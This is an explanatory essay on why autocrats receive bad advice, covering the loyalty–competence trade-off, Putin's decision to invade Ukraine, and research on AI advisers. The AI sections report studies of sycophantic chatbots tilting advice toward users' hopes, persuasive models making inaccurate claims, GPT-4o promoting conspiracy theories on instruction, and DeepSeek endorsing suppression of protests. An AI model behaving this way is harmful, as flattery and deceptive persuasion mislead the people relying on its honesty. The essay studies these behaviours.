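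The example also differs from the war in Ukraine in the kind of mistake made. The mediocre adviser makes far more mistakes, but most of them are needless precautions, and the ruler falls less often. This result doesn't depend on the example's numbers, because a ruler in the model who has more to lose switches to a worse adviser in order to lower the chance of falling in a given challenge. The invasion was reckless, which is close to the opposite of excessive caution. Egorov and Sonin explain the difference by pointing out that the same weak advisers also advise on matters where nobody is plotting, and there their incompetence does harm without making the ruler safer. They say that the disasters they discuss, including this one, came from poor advice and not from treason. That is plausible, but it isn't derived from the model.

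The model always has an equilibrium in which every winner kills the loser, because anyone who expects to die after losing has nothing to gain from mercy. Under some conditions, it also has an equilibrium in which winners spare losers who have never killed anyone, so rulers can risk choosing better advisers. Egorov and Sonin compare this second equilibrium with nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once and General Santa Anna returned at least five times. A committee of advisers also lets a ruler risk hiring slightly more competent people, because one adviser's lie is less likely to bring down the ruler if another adviser might tell the truth.

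### Does the theory fit Russia?

In the years before the invasion, the Russian state became much more repressive. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning in 2020, and the government imprisoned him the next year. Over time, Putin came to rely more on old personal connections than on professional bureaucrats, and he gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

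The timing fits less well, because Patrushev and Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, had both held their posts since 2008, and Beseda had led the Fifth Service since 2009. If rising stakes had made Putin replace competent security chiefs with loyal ones, more of the top posts should have changed hands. He may have kept the same people and stopped listening to everyone else, which would match Kortunov's account. But the model is about whom a ruler appoints, so it doesn't really describe that change.

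The first version of the theory, Egorov and Sonin (2023), appeared after the invasion, and a theory built to explain an event deserves little credit for fitting it. The 2011 model deserves more credit because it predates the invasion. But one of its authors called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning it gives a rough idea of how things work and is often no use for precise forecasts. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. He and his colleagues are working on one in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to seize power.

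Evidence from other countries is mixed. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu finding that autocrats increasingly pursue bad policies towards the end of their rule. The best counterexample they give to their own theory is Francisco Franco, the Spanish dictator, who appointed capable economic reformers nearly two decades after taking power. They reply that repression in Spain had fallen sharply by then, as their theory would require. They also concede that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after badly underestimating what would follow, even though it is a democracy and George W. Bush did not expect to be killed if he lost an election.

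Loyal people can also bring accurate news, as Mao's bodyguards did, if they have no false reports of their own to defend. In Russia, the agency that had spent years assuring the Kremlin of its influence in Ukraine also reported on whether that influence was real.

### Did Putin take an informed gamble?

Much of the information Putin needed was available to him, some of it in newspapers. In December 2021 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that a third of Ukrainians would take up arms if Russian troops came to their town. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on the Russian general staff, warned in a Moscow military weekly that Ukrainians would fight, and he mocked predictions of a quick victory. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, released an open letter opposing the war and calling on Putin to resign. Burns had delivered his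 warning in person to people close to Putin.

Putin also had reasons to expect success. His seizure of Crimea in 2014 had done Russia little harm, and his intervention in Syria had kept an ally in power. Ukraine's army was getting stronger each year, which was a reason not to wait. If the FSB and the Pentagon both expected Kyiv to fall quickly, a well-informed ruler might have expected it too, and the decision to invade could have been reasonable at the time even though it went badly.

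Russia's failure to prepare for a long war counts against this view. Suppose a ruler would gain as much from a successful invasion as they would lose from a failed one. The ruler should then invade if the chance of success is above 50%. A ruler who puts it at 95% and one who puts it at 60% will both invade, but the second sees a 40% chance of failure and should prepare for a long war. Russia sent fewer than 200,000 troops into a country of about 40 million people and did not call up reservists until September. It left its foreign currency reserves exposed to sanctions and did not tell many of its soldiers about the invasion beforehand. These look like the preparations of a ruler who was nearly certain of success.

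Secrecy is a reasonable but weak explanation for why the Kremlin did not prepare for failure. Calling up reservists or bringing home $300 billion would have revealed that war was coming, but the Kremlin had already known for three months that the Americans had its plans.

Putin's treatment of the FSB afterwards doesn't settle the question. Early reports said Beseda was under house arrest, while American officials later told the Post they had seen no evidence of Putin holding anyone to account, as an interviewer for RFE/RL pointed out. In March 2025 Beseda was representing Russia in talks with the United States. Putin may have valued loyalty more than accuracy, or he may have known the FSB had told him what he wanted to hear. It is also possible that the FSB's advice was sound and he ignored it, in which case he had no reason to punish it.

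Most likely, warnings reached the Kremlin, but Putin gave them little weight and expected to win quickly. If so, both explanations are partly right, because he did gamble but badly misjudged the odds. Poor reports from the Fifth Service probably made his misjudgment worse. But his essay shows that he had strong views about Ukraine well before the final decision, and officers may have written their reports to suit those views. A more competent adviser would have helped only if Putin had been willing to believe unwelcome news.

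Neither Khodaryonok nor Ivashov could make Putin answer their arguments. No Russian institution was both able and willing to block the invasion, and he faced no serious rival at the next election. Misjudging a war can still bring down a ruler, as it did General Galtieri of Argentina after the Falklands War in 1982, but that happens too late to prevent the mistake.

### Why some dictators want a freer press

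Dictators can also find out what is going on by letting journalists report it. Egorov and Sonin studied this with the economist Sergei Guriev in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). A dictator needs officials to do their jobs well but can't watch them all. Free media reveal which officials are failing, so the dictator can reward or punish the right people. But citizens learn from the same reports how badly the country is run, which makes a revolt more likely.

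How a dictator weighs the information from critical reporting against holding on to power depends on where the money comes from. Without oil, income depends on a working economy, which needs competent officials, so the dictator may tolerate critical reporting. A dictator with oil can grow rich even when officials do poor work. The information is then worth less and holding on to power is worth more, so censorship is the better choice.

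Suppose, as an invented example, that free media make officials perform better, which raises a dictator's tax income from ordinary business by 20%. Free media also add two percentage points to the chance of a revolt that removes the dictator from power, which would mean losing five years' income. One dictator earns 100 a year, all from these taxes. Free media would add 20 to this income, and the extra risk would cost 10 (2% of 500), so this dictator should allow them. Another earns 10 from these taxes and 290 from oil. Free media would add only 2, and the extra risk would cost 30 (2% of 1,500), so this dictator should not allow them.

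Egorov and colleagues tested the idea by comparing each of many countries with itself over several years, so that lasting national differences such as culture or colonial history could not drive the result. The media were less free when a country had more oil wealth, especially in non-democracies. This held after they allowed for income, the size of government and other factors.

Russia loosely fits the pattern. Gorbachev relaxed censorship in the late 1980s, when oil was cheap, and Putin brought the main television networks under control from 2000, as the price recovered. But oil money also pays for police and lets a government buy television stations, so it is hard to tell from the statistics whether a ruler has stopped needing journalists or can now afford to silence them.

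This is some of the best evidence for step 3, the claim that elites listen to people they need, because it covers many countries and does not depend on one leader's personality. But it is limited, because the dictator in the model wants to learn about officials' failures and not the dictator's own. Peter Lorentzen's work on Chinese censorship describes a government that tolerates investigations of local officials but restricts them when discontent is high. A press like that might have exposed false harvest reports, but it would probably not have been free to call the invasion of Ukraine a mistake.

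AI could put a government in a similar position to an oil state, though this is an analogy that the 2009 study does not test. If a few data centres brought in most of a ruler's income, the ruler would depend less on the health of the rest of the economy. Unlike oil, AI labour could also replace the officials whose work the journalists were checking.

The analogy with oil is weak in two places. Oil sells at a world price to almost anyone, whereas an AI company's customers can switch to a competitor, so AI income may depend much more on performance. Oil is also easy to measure, while a ruler with a million AI agents would still need to find out whether they were doing their jobs. The ruler could consult logs and other AI systems before turning to newspapers, and so could be well informed about the agents' work while hearing nothing from citizens.

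### Choosing among advisers

Leaders who don't fear a coup also have trouble getting honest advice. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) consider a leader who can consult one or two people. The first mostly shares the leader's aims but knows less, or knows only what the leader already knows. The second has better, independent information but wants a different policy.

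It seems obvious that a leader who can afford both should listen to both. But adding the first adviser can make the second start lying. Suppose that the choice is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on defence, and that an adviser wants a figure higher than the leader's by an amount $b$. A false report raises the leader's choice by $\Delta$. The lie is worth telling only if it takes the choice closer to the adviser's own target, so the adviser is honest as long as

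$$b \le \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

When the leader has one private clue and hears from one adviser, $\Delta$ is 1/4 in the basic model, and the adviser is honest if $b$ is at most 0.125. If a second, equally well-informed adviser joins, each report moves the leader less, so $\Delta$ falls to 1/5 and the limit on $b$ falls to 0.1. An adviser with a bias of 0.11 would therefore be honest as the only adviser but lie once the second joined, because a lie would no longer push the leader far past the decision the adviser wants.

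The leader's best choice can therefore change twice as the expert's aims move away from the leader's. While their aims are close, the leader should consult both advisers. If they differ more, the leader should drop the loyal adviser so that the expert stays honest. If they differ too much, the leader should keep only the loyal one. Migrow and colleagues use this to explain why a new leader from a different political camp may dismiss very capable officials. They also find that a leader who is at first unsure of an expert's aims, but later thinks they are probably close to the leader's own, may do best to bring back a loyal adviser alongside the expert.

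Their leader's power is not under threat, a large difference from Putin's position. They also assume that the leader wants the right answer. They mention that the Bush administration included both Colin Powell, who opposed the Iraq War, and Donald Rumsfeld, who supported it. Bush invaded Iraq even though he had the mix of views that Putin seems to have lacked.

Experts can also stay silent, even when they cannot lie. In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) study an adviser who can hide a report but not falsify it, and who likes the status quo more than the leader does. In one of their examples, an ambassador suspects that the president's appointees want evidence of foreign corruption to use against a political rival, and keeps quiet about the corruption.

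Competence makes this worse because leaders act more boldly on a good expert's report. Suppose an adviser wants only a quarter of the change that the leader would make after seeing a report. The report points to a change of 2, and the leader would move by 1 if the adviser were middling and by 1.6 if the adviser were excellent. Without a report, the leader would do nothing. In the model, the harm to the adviser grows with the square of the distance from what they want, so revealing the report increases the harm by 0.5 for the middling adviser and by 1.28 for the excellent one. If leaders reward a useful report with a benefit worth 1, the middling adviser will hand it over and the excellent one won't. A leader may therefore get more from an adviser of limited ability, even with no risk of betrayal.

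Forcing advisers to disclose everything helps if they already have the information. But Denisenko and colleagues show that when advisers can choose what to find out, the rule can discourage the most competent ones from looking. An intelligence officer who would have to hand over a poll showing that Ukrainians were ready to fight might decide not to commission a poll at all.

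## AI advisers to leaders

Leaders who suspect that their staff are hiding bad news can now ask an AI system the same questions. They might get a franker answer, since a chatbot has no job to lose. They might also get more flattery than they already do, because AI systems tend to be sycophantic. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on ordinary people, so any conclusion about presidents and chief executives is partly guesswork.

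### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They gave the models 3,027 everyday requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted how many of each model's clear verdicts approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

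The main finding was that the models affirmed users' actions more often than people did, by about 49 percentage points, according to The Decoder. On the everyday requests, people approved 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, ranging from about 77% for the least sycophantic model to about 94% for the most. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit users whom the forum had condemned, and approved of 47% of the harmful acts.

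These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 everyday requests, so it didn't endorse 87% of everything users proposed. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

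Participants trusted the flattering replies more and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Learning that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less but did not make it less persuasive. Flattery also had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so a leader who turns to AI because human staff all seem to have an agenda may be more susceptible to it.

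The participants were not leaders, though, and they discussed personal conflicts rather than budgets or wars. Every reply also took a side, so the experiments can't show whether flattered people judged worse than they would have with no advice.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without advice, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

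The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. They also gave slightly more accurate answers to questions that had a correct one. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen, as it would if flattery entrenched people's views. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it.

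Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a chatbot usually gives six reasons for a user's plan and two against. If it gives four of each this time, the user has learned something unwelcome, even if the chatbot never criticises the plan. In line with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least once a week.

The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice, so a flattering chatbot may be worse than a frank one but still better than no advice. People also care much more about whether they wronged a friend than about how to split an imaginary investment. I expect a leader's feelings about a favourite policy to be closer to how people feel about wronging a friend.

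### Why expecting flattery is not enough

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and aims both to be accurate and to leave that person feeling that things are going well. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who don't expect this mistake the flattery for information, and even those who expect it and filter out the predictable part learn less than they would from an honest adviser.

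When an AI tries to please people, its advice also depends less on the facts. If it always added 20 points to a president's approval rating, the president could simply subtract 20, but no fixed correction can recover the information lost when the advice depends less on the facts.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. It is not Egorov and Sonin's own model, but it has similar properties. Let $\theta$ be the true percentage of the public that supports a president's reform, $\mu$ the percentage the president expects and $p$ the percentage the president hopes for. The AI reports a figure $m$. The president gives it a weight of $k$ and ends up believing $b = (1-k)\mu + km$. A president who already knows a lot about the subject has a low $k$. The AI chooses $m$ to minimise

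$$(m-\theta)^2 + \lambda\,(b-p)^2.$$

The first term is the cost of being inaccurate, the second is the cost of disappointing the president, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second one matters. The best choice is

$$m = \frac{\theta + \lambda k\,[\,p-(1-k)\mu\,]}{1+\lambda k^2}.$$

The table sets $\lambda$ at 1 and gives every president the same hope, that 80% of the public supports the reform.

| President | AI's figure if true support is 40% | AI's figure if true support is 60% |
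|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing ($k=1$) | 60% | 70% |
| Knows something ($k=0.5$), expects 50% | 54% | 70% |
| Knows a lot ($k=0.2$), expects 50% | 46% | 65% |
| Knows something ($k=0.5$), expects 80% | 48% | 64% |

A real difference of 20 points looks like 10 to a president who doesn't know the formula. A president who knew it could work back from 60% to 40%. But if the AI said only that support was "somewhere between 60% and 70%", even this president could conclude only that the true figure was between 40% and 60%, a range of 20 points instead of the 10 that the same statement from an honest AI would leave.

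A well-informed president gets better advice, as in Egorov and Sonin's model. In the example, this is because they barely react to the AI's figure, so flattery would achieve little and accuracy matters more.

The second and fourth presidents have the same hopes and know the same amount, but the AI exaggerates more for the second, who expects 50%, because the fourth already believes the good news and doesn't need the AI to supply it. The fourth still ends up further from the truth, but mostly because of their prior beliefs. Egorov and Sonin likewise find that the distortion matters most when people's preferences and prior beliefs diverge, which goes against the usual worry about echo chambers. So the leader most at risk from the AI's distortion is one who fears that a war is going badly and wants to hear otherwise.

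Learning to discount flattery may not solve the problem either. Egorov and Sonin find that more sophisticated users can interpret advice better and yet receive worse advice, possibly because pleasing someone who discounts good news takes more exaggeration.

Under their model, one could test an AI adviser without knowing the truth by varying the user's stated hopes and expectations separately. In the example, suppose a president who knows nothing claims to hope for 50% and later for 80%. If the AI's figure rises by 15 points, half of any change in hopes shows up in the advice, so only half of any change in the facts does. A leader's staff could run a test like this in an afternoon, if they were willing to take the risk.

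### From ordinary users to rulers

Egorov and Sonin write about individuals in general, and their interest in polarisation suggests they have citizens in mind. Applying the model to rulers is an extra step. Rulers have intelligence services, so on some subjects they should be among the well-informed users who get good advice. But they may know very little about subjects that everyone around them is afraid to discuss, and there the model predicts a stronger tilt.

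It is also hard for rulers to hide which answer they want. A model that had read Putin's 2021 essay on Ukraine could have guessed what he hoped to hear, even if he had phrased his question neutrally.

*Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis*, a forum post, compares sycophantic chatbots with the human yes-men around chief executives and presidents. It suggests that over time leaders keep the people who agree with them, much as users pick flattering models, and so lose touch with reality. Its main example is Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. The post offers no data for this hypothesis. One commenter objects that figures on profit and market share keep chief executives in touch with reality, while another replies that dictators can make the world around them fit their beliefs. Mao's officials did roughly this by staging what visiting leaders saw.

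In May 2026 Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis", according to Angelo (2026), in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering*. He thinks this is because they see a demonstration that works and overlook the next 10 or 20 things that employees must do before the result is useful, not because AI flatters them. His suggested remedy was that they use AI "a *ton*". This is one man's opinion, and he sells software to the companies those executives run.

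This evidence does not compare AI with leaders' existing advisers. The human baseline in the *Science* study came from strangers online, who had nothing to fear from the person asking. A dictator's ministers might well approve of his plans more than 87% of the time. An AI could therefore be very sycophantic by ordinary standards and still be franker than those ministers.

### An adviser with no career to protect

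A human adviser who brings bad news may lose their job or, in some countries, go to prison, while an AI system faces neither risk. A leader can also ask it for the strongest objection to a plan without revealing any doubts to colleagues. AI might also ease the trade-off dictators face between loyalty and competence in their advisers, because a rival can't win over an AI system by offering it a government post.

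Asking for objections probably helps. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved further from their initial leanings in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Wording also matters. *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute which found that chatbots are less sycophantic when they first turn a user's statement into a question. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told O'Brien that models become more sycophantic as users become more emphatic. A leader would therefore do better to ask whether a plan will work than to say that it will.

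But the people who set up a leader's AI have careers to protect. They choose the model, write its instructions and decide which documents it can read. If they are afraid of the leader, they can make the AI more encouraging without telling anyone. The leader may then trust the AI more than a nervous minister because it sounds impartial.

Forecasting contests show how good AI advice can be when it doesn't have to please anyone. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. A year earlier, a bot run by Metaculus had finished 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

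Metaculus also compares teams of AI systems with teams of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals scored an average of 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, a statistical tie. Professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The result depends heavily on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 lost by about 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also puts AI level with elite human forecasters on a separate test.

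Leaders could use AI forecasters now. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, which makes it slower and more expensive than a chatbot. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes three companies' AI forecasts and the reasoning behind them, alongside forecasts from human experts. When a forecast includes its reasoning, a leader who dislikes it can at least see how it was reached.

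I think this is the best evidence that AI could inform leaders better than their staff do. A forecaster with a public record of accuracy and no stake in the FSB's reputation would have been useful to the Kremlin in early 2022. But forecasting contests reward only accuracy, while a ruler's own system might have other incentives. Contest questions also have answers that everyone can check later. A ruler often wants to know what would happen under each of several policies, but can check only the forecast for the policy he chooses.

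Forecasts don't help with moral errors either. A perfect forecast of cotton prices would have given a Southern planter no reason to think slavery was wrong.

### Data that confirm a government's beliefs

AI forecasters also depend on the information available to them. Before the invasion, a model could have found evidence that many Ukrainians would fight, because independent pollsters in Ukraine published their results. Rulers who want to know what their own citizens think may have much less evidence to use.

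In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI could solve this problem for dictators, because the desire to concentrate all information in one place, a handicap in the twentieth century, could become an advantage in the twenty-first. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued the opposite. Democratic governments learn that they are wrong from elections, opposition parties and newspapers, but autocrats have few such sources. If they rely on machine learning instead, their own assumptions will shape the data, and they will get those assumptions back as findings.

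One of their examples is a system that learns to spot dissidents from arrest records. Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but the police distrust the first and have made 60 arrests there and 40 in the second. The system sends 60 of its 100 officers to the first district and 40 to the second, and each officer arrests one person. The new arrests are again split 60 to 40, which seems to confirm that the first district has 50% more dissidents than the second. The same thing will happen every year. Police forces in democracies can make the same mistake, but the people they wrongly target can protest or go to the press.

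The essay offered little direct evidence for its argument. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Henry Farrell himself called the essay's boldest statements "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. Yang reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so the AI has few examples of what they would otherwise say. Adding more data of the same kind barely improved its accuracy.

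Collecting more opinions does not correct for opponents who stay silent. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 citizens oppose a policy, but only one opponent in ten says so, while all 600 supporters speak up. The government sees 640 opinions, about 6% of them opposed. Collecting ten times as many would still give about 6%. If a crackdown then halves the number of opponents who speak, the figure falls to about 3%, and the policy seems to be gaining support.

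Farrell says that adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write freely, made the AI significantly more accurate. So an autocrat's AI may depend on free speech in other countries. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, is more doubtful about this remedy in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), because dissidents inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. He adds that China still needs human censors to judge ambiguous cases. Law's activism may bias his view, but leaked documents about China's exported censorship systems also describe human analysts reviewing what the AI flags.

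Even with good data, someone has to set how readily a system flags people as plotters. Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, calls this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma". In an invented city of a million people with 100 real plotters, a sensitive system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people. A system that requires stronger evidence wrongly flags only about 1,000 but misses half the plotters. A frightened ruler will probably prefer the sensitive system. The 10,000 and their families then learn to say less, which makes the next round of data worse.

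This argument has limits. Yang tested whether AI could recognise forbidden posts, not whether it could estimate how many people oppose a policy. Governments can also run secret opinion polls, and China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without knowing exactly what its citizens think. AI can also help establish physical facts without anyone having to speak up. For example, it can help estimate the size of a harvest from satellite images, though Mao could not have learned from those images that peasants hated the communes.

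### Models that avoid politics

Censorship can also affect an AI's answers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models at most 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

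The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that they did not prove regulation caused the refusals. They tested models from 2023 and early 2025, but a newer study also found signs of censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 accurate claims that are critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic, but censorship explained part of the results for two Chinese developers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT also refused very many questions about political figures when asked in Russian, although some refusals may only mean that a model did not recognise a name.

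These are the versions that the public uses, and a leader could order one without the restrictions. Pan and Xu's results suggest that this might work fairly well. The models' country of origin affected how freely they answered much more than the language did. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main reason they didn't answer, they should have answered far more freely in English. Much of the failure to answer is therefore probably deliberate, and a developer who added a restriction can usually remove it.

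Propaganda in the training data would be harder to remove. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes a 2026 study in *Nature* that searched a widely used training dataset and found more than 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared substantial phrasing with state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese text, but as much as 23% of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only about 12% of them came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave most of them in the data.

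After researchers trained a small model on additional scripted news, its answers were more favourable to China than the unmodified model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial chatbots also tended to describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. A leader who asked such a system how the country was doing might get a version of the government's own press releases, written as if by a neutral expert. Asking in English would help, but only a leader who already suspected the problem would think to do so.

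An adviser like this could also reinforce moral errors. *DeepSeek for healthcare* asked DeepSeek about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, where parents had protested. The model supported suppressing the protests and restricting press coverage, to prevent false information from causing "unnecessary social panic". An official in Beijing who followed this advice would have silenced the parents and reporters who knew most about what was happening to the children. This is a single example, however, and no study has shown an official acting on such advice.

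## Chatbots as a source of the public's beliefs

The systems that advise leaders also answer everyone else's questions. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). One in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics, according to a survey that the political economist Andrew Hall describes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026).

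Someone who asks a chatbot which party would do most about rents is using it much as voters in Erie County used a well-informed neighbour. But a company can correct or introduce a false answer for all of its chatbot's users at once.

### How far a conversation moves people

The UK's AI Security Institute ran the largest study of AI persuasion so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 AI models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to take on one of 707 issues and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

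Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Of the chatbots' claims that the team checked, 81% were accurate, but the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78% otherwise. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had started out opposed. That combination made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

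Lying didn't in itself seem to make models more persuasive. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may simply make false claims when they run out of true ones.

Persuasive AI may not stay limited to the largest companies, either. Training a model with ten times the computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. A small, freely available model persuaded people about as well as the older GPT-4o when a second model chose the best of at least 12 draft replies.

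Elections are a harder test, because most voters have already picked a side. David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before three national elections, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, which had 1,530 and 2,118 participants, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

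*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. In Zaller's model, such people often keep their opinions because political messages rarely reach them. Paying them to chat about an election ensures that they receive those messages. A chatbot they already use for recipes and homework might also expose them to political messages, if they ever ask it about politics.

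AI can also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters had extra coaching, AI lost this lead when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, which reduced its checkable claims per conversation from 37 to about 12.

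These effects mostly wore off. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but nobody knows whether the effects of regular conversations would accumulate. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A trusted friend might be more persuasive than a champion debater, so these results don't show that chatbots would persuade people better than ordinary opinion leaders do.

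### Correcting conspiracy theories and spreading them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with an AI substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Most earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had achieved little. Later experiments found that the effect came mostly from the AI's facts and evidence, and that the method still worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

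Old conspiracy theories are relatively easy to rebut because investigators have spent decades collecting evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI could reduce belief in new ones. They ran experiments within days of two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people for the first experiment and 1,042 for the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Talking to the AI about the conspiracy reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100, compared with talking to it about something else. It also worked better than reading a list of the known facts.

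After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on facts and more on pointing out how much was still unknown. The conversations made people doubt their own theories but did not make them trust the official explanation. Evidence of longer-lasting benefits is mixed. Two months later, people who had talked to the AI about the Trump shooting were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. The conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on what people believed about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later.

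The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue for it or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model with its safeguards removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The standard version of GPT-4o was almost as likely to promote conspiracy theories, and about as effective at it. People also trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory than after it had argued against it.

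The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but hardly changed its ability to debunk them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Whether a chatbot corrects or misleads people can therefore depend on a few lines of instructions that its users never see.

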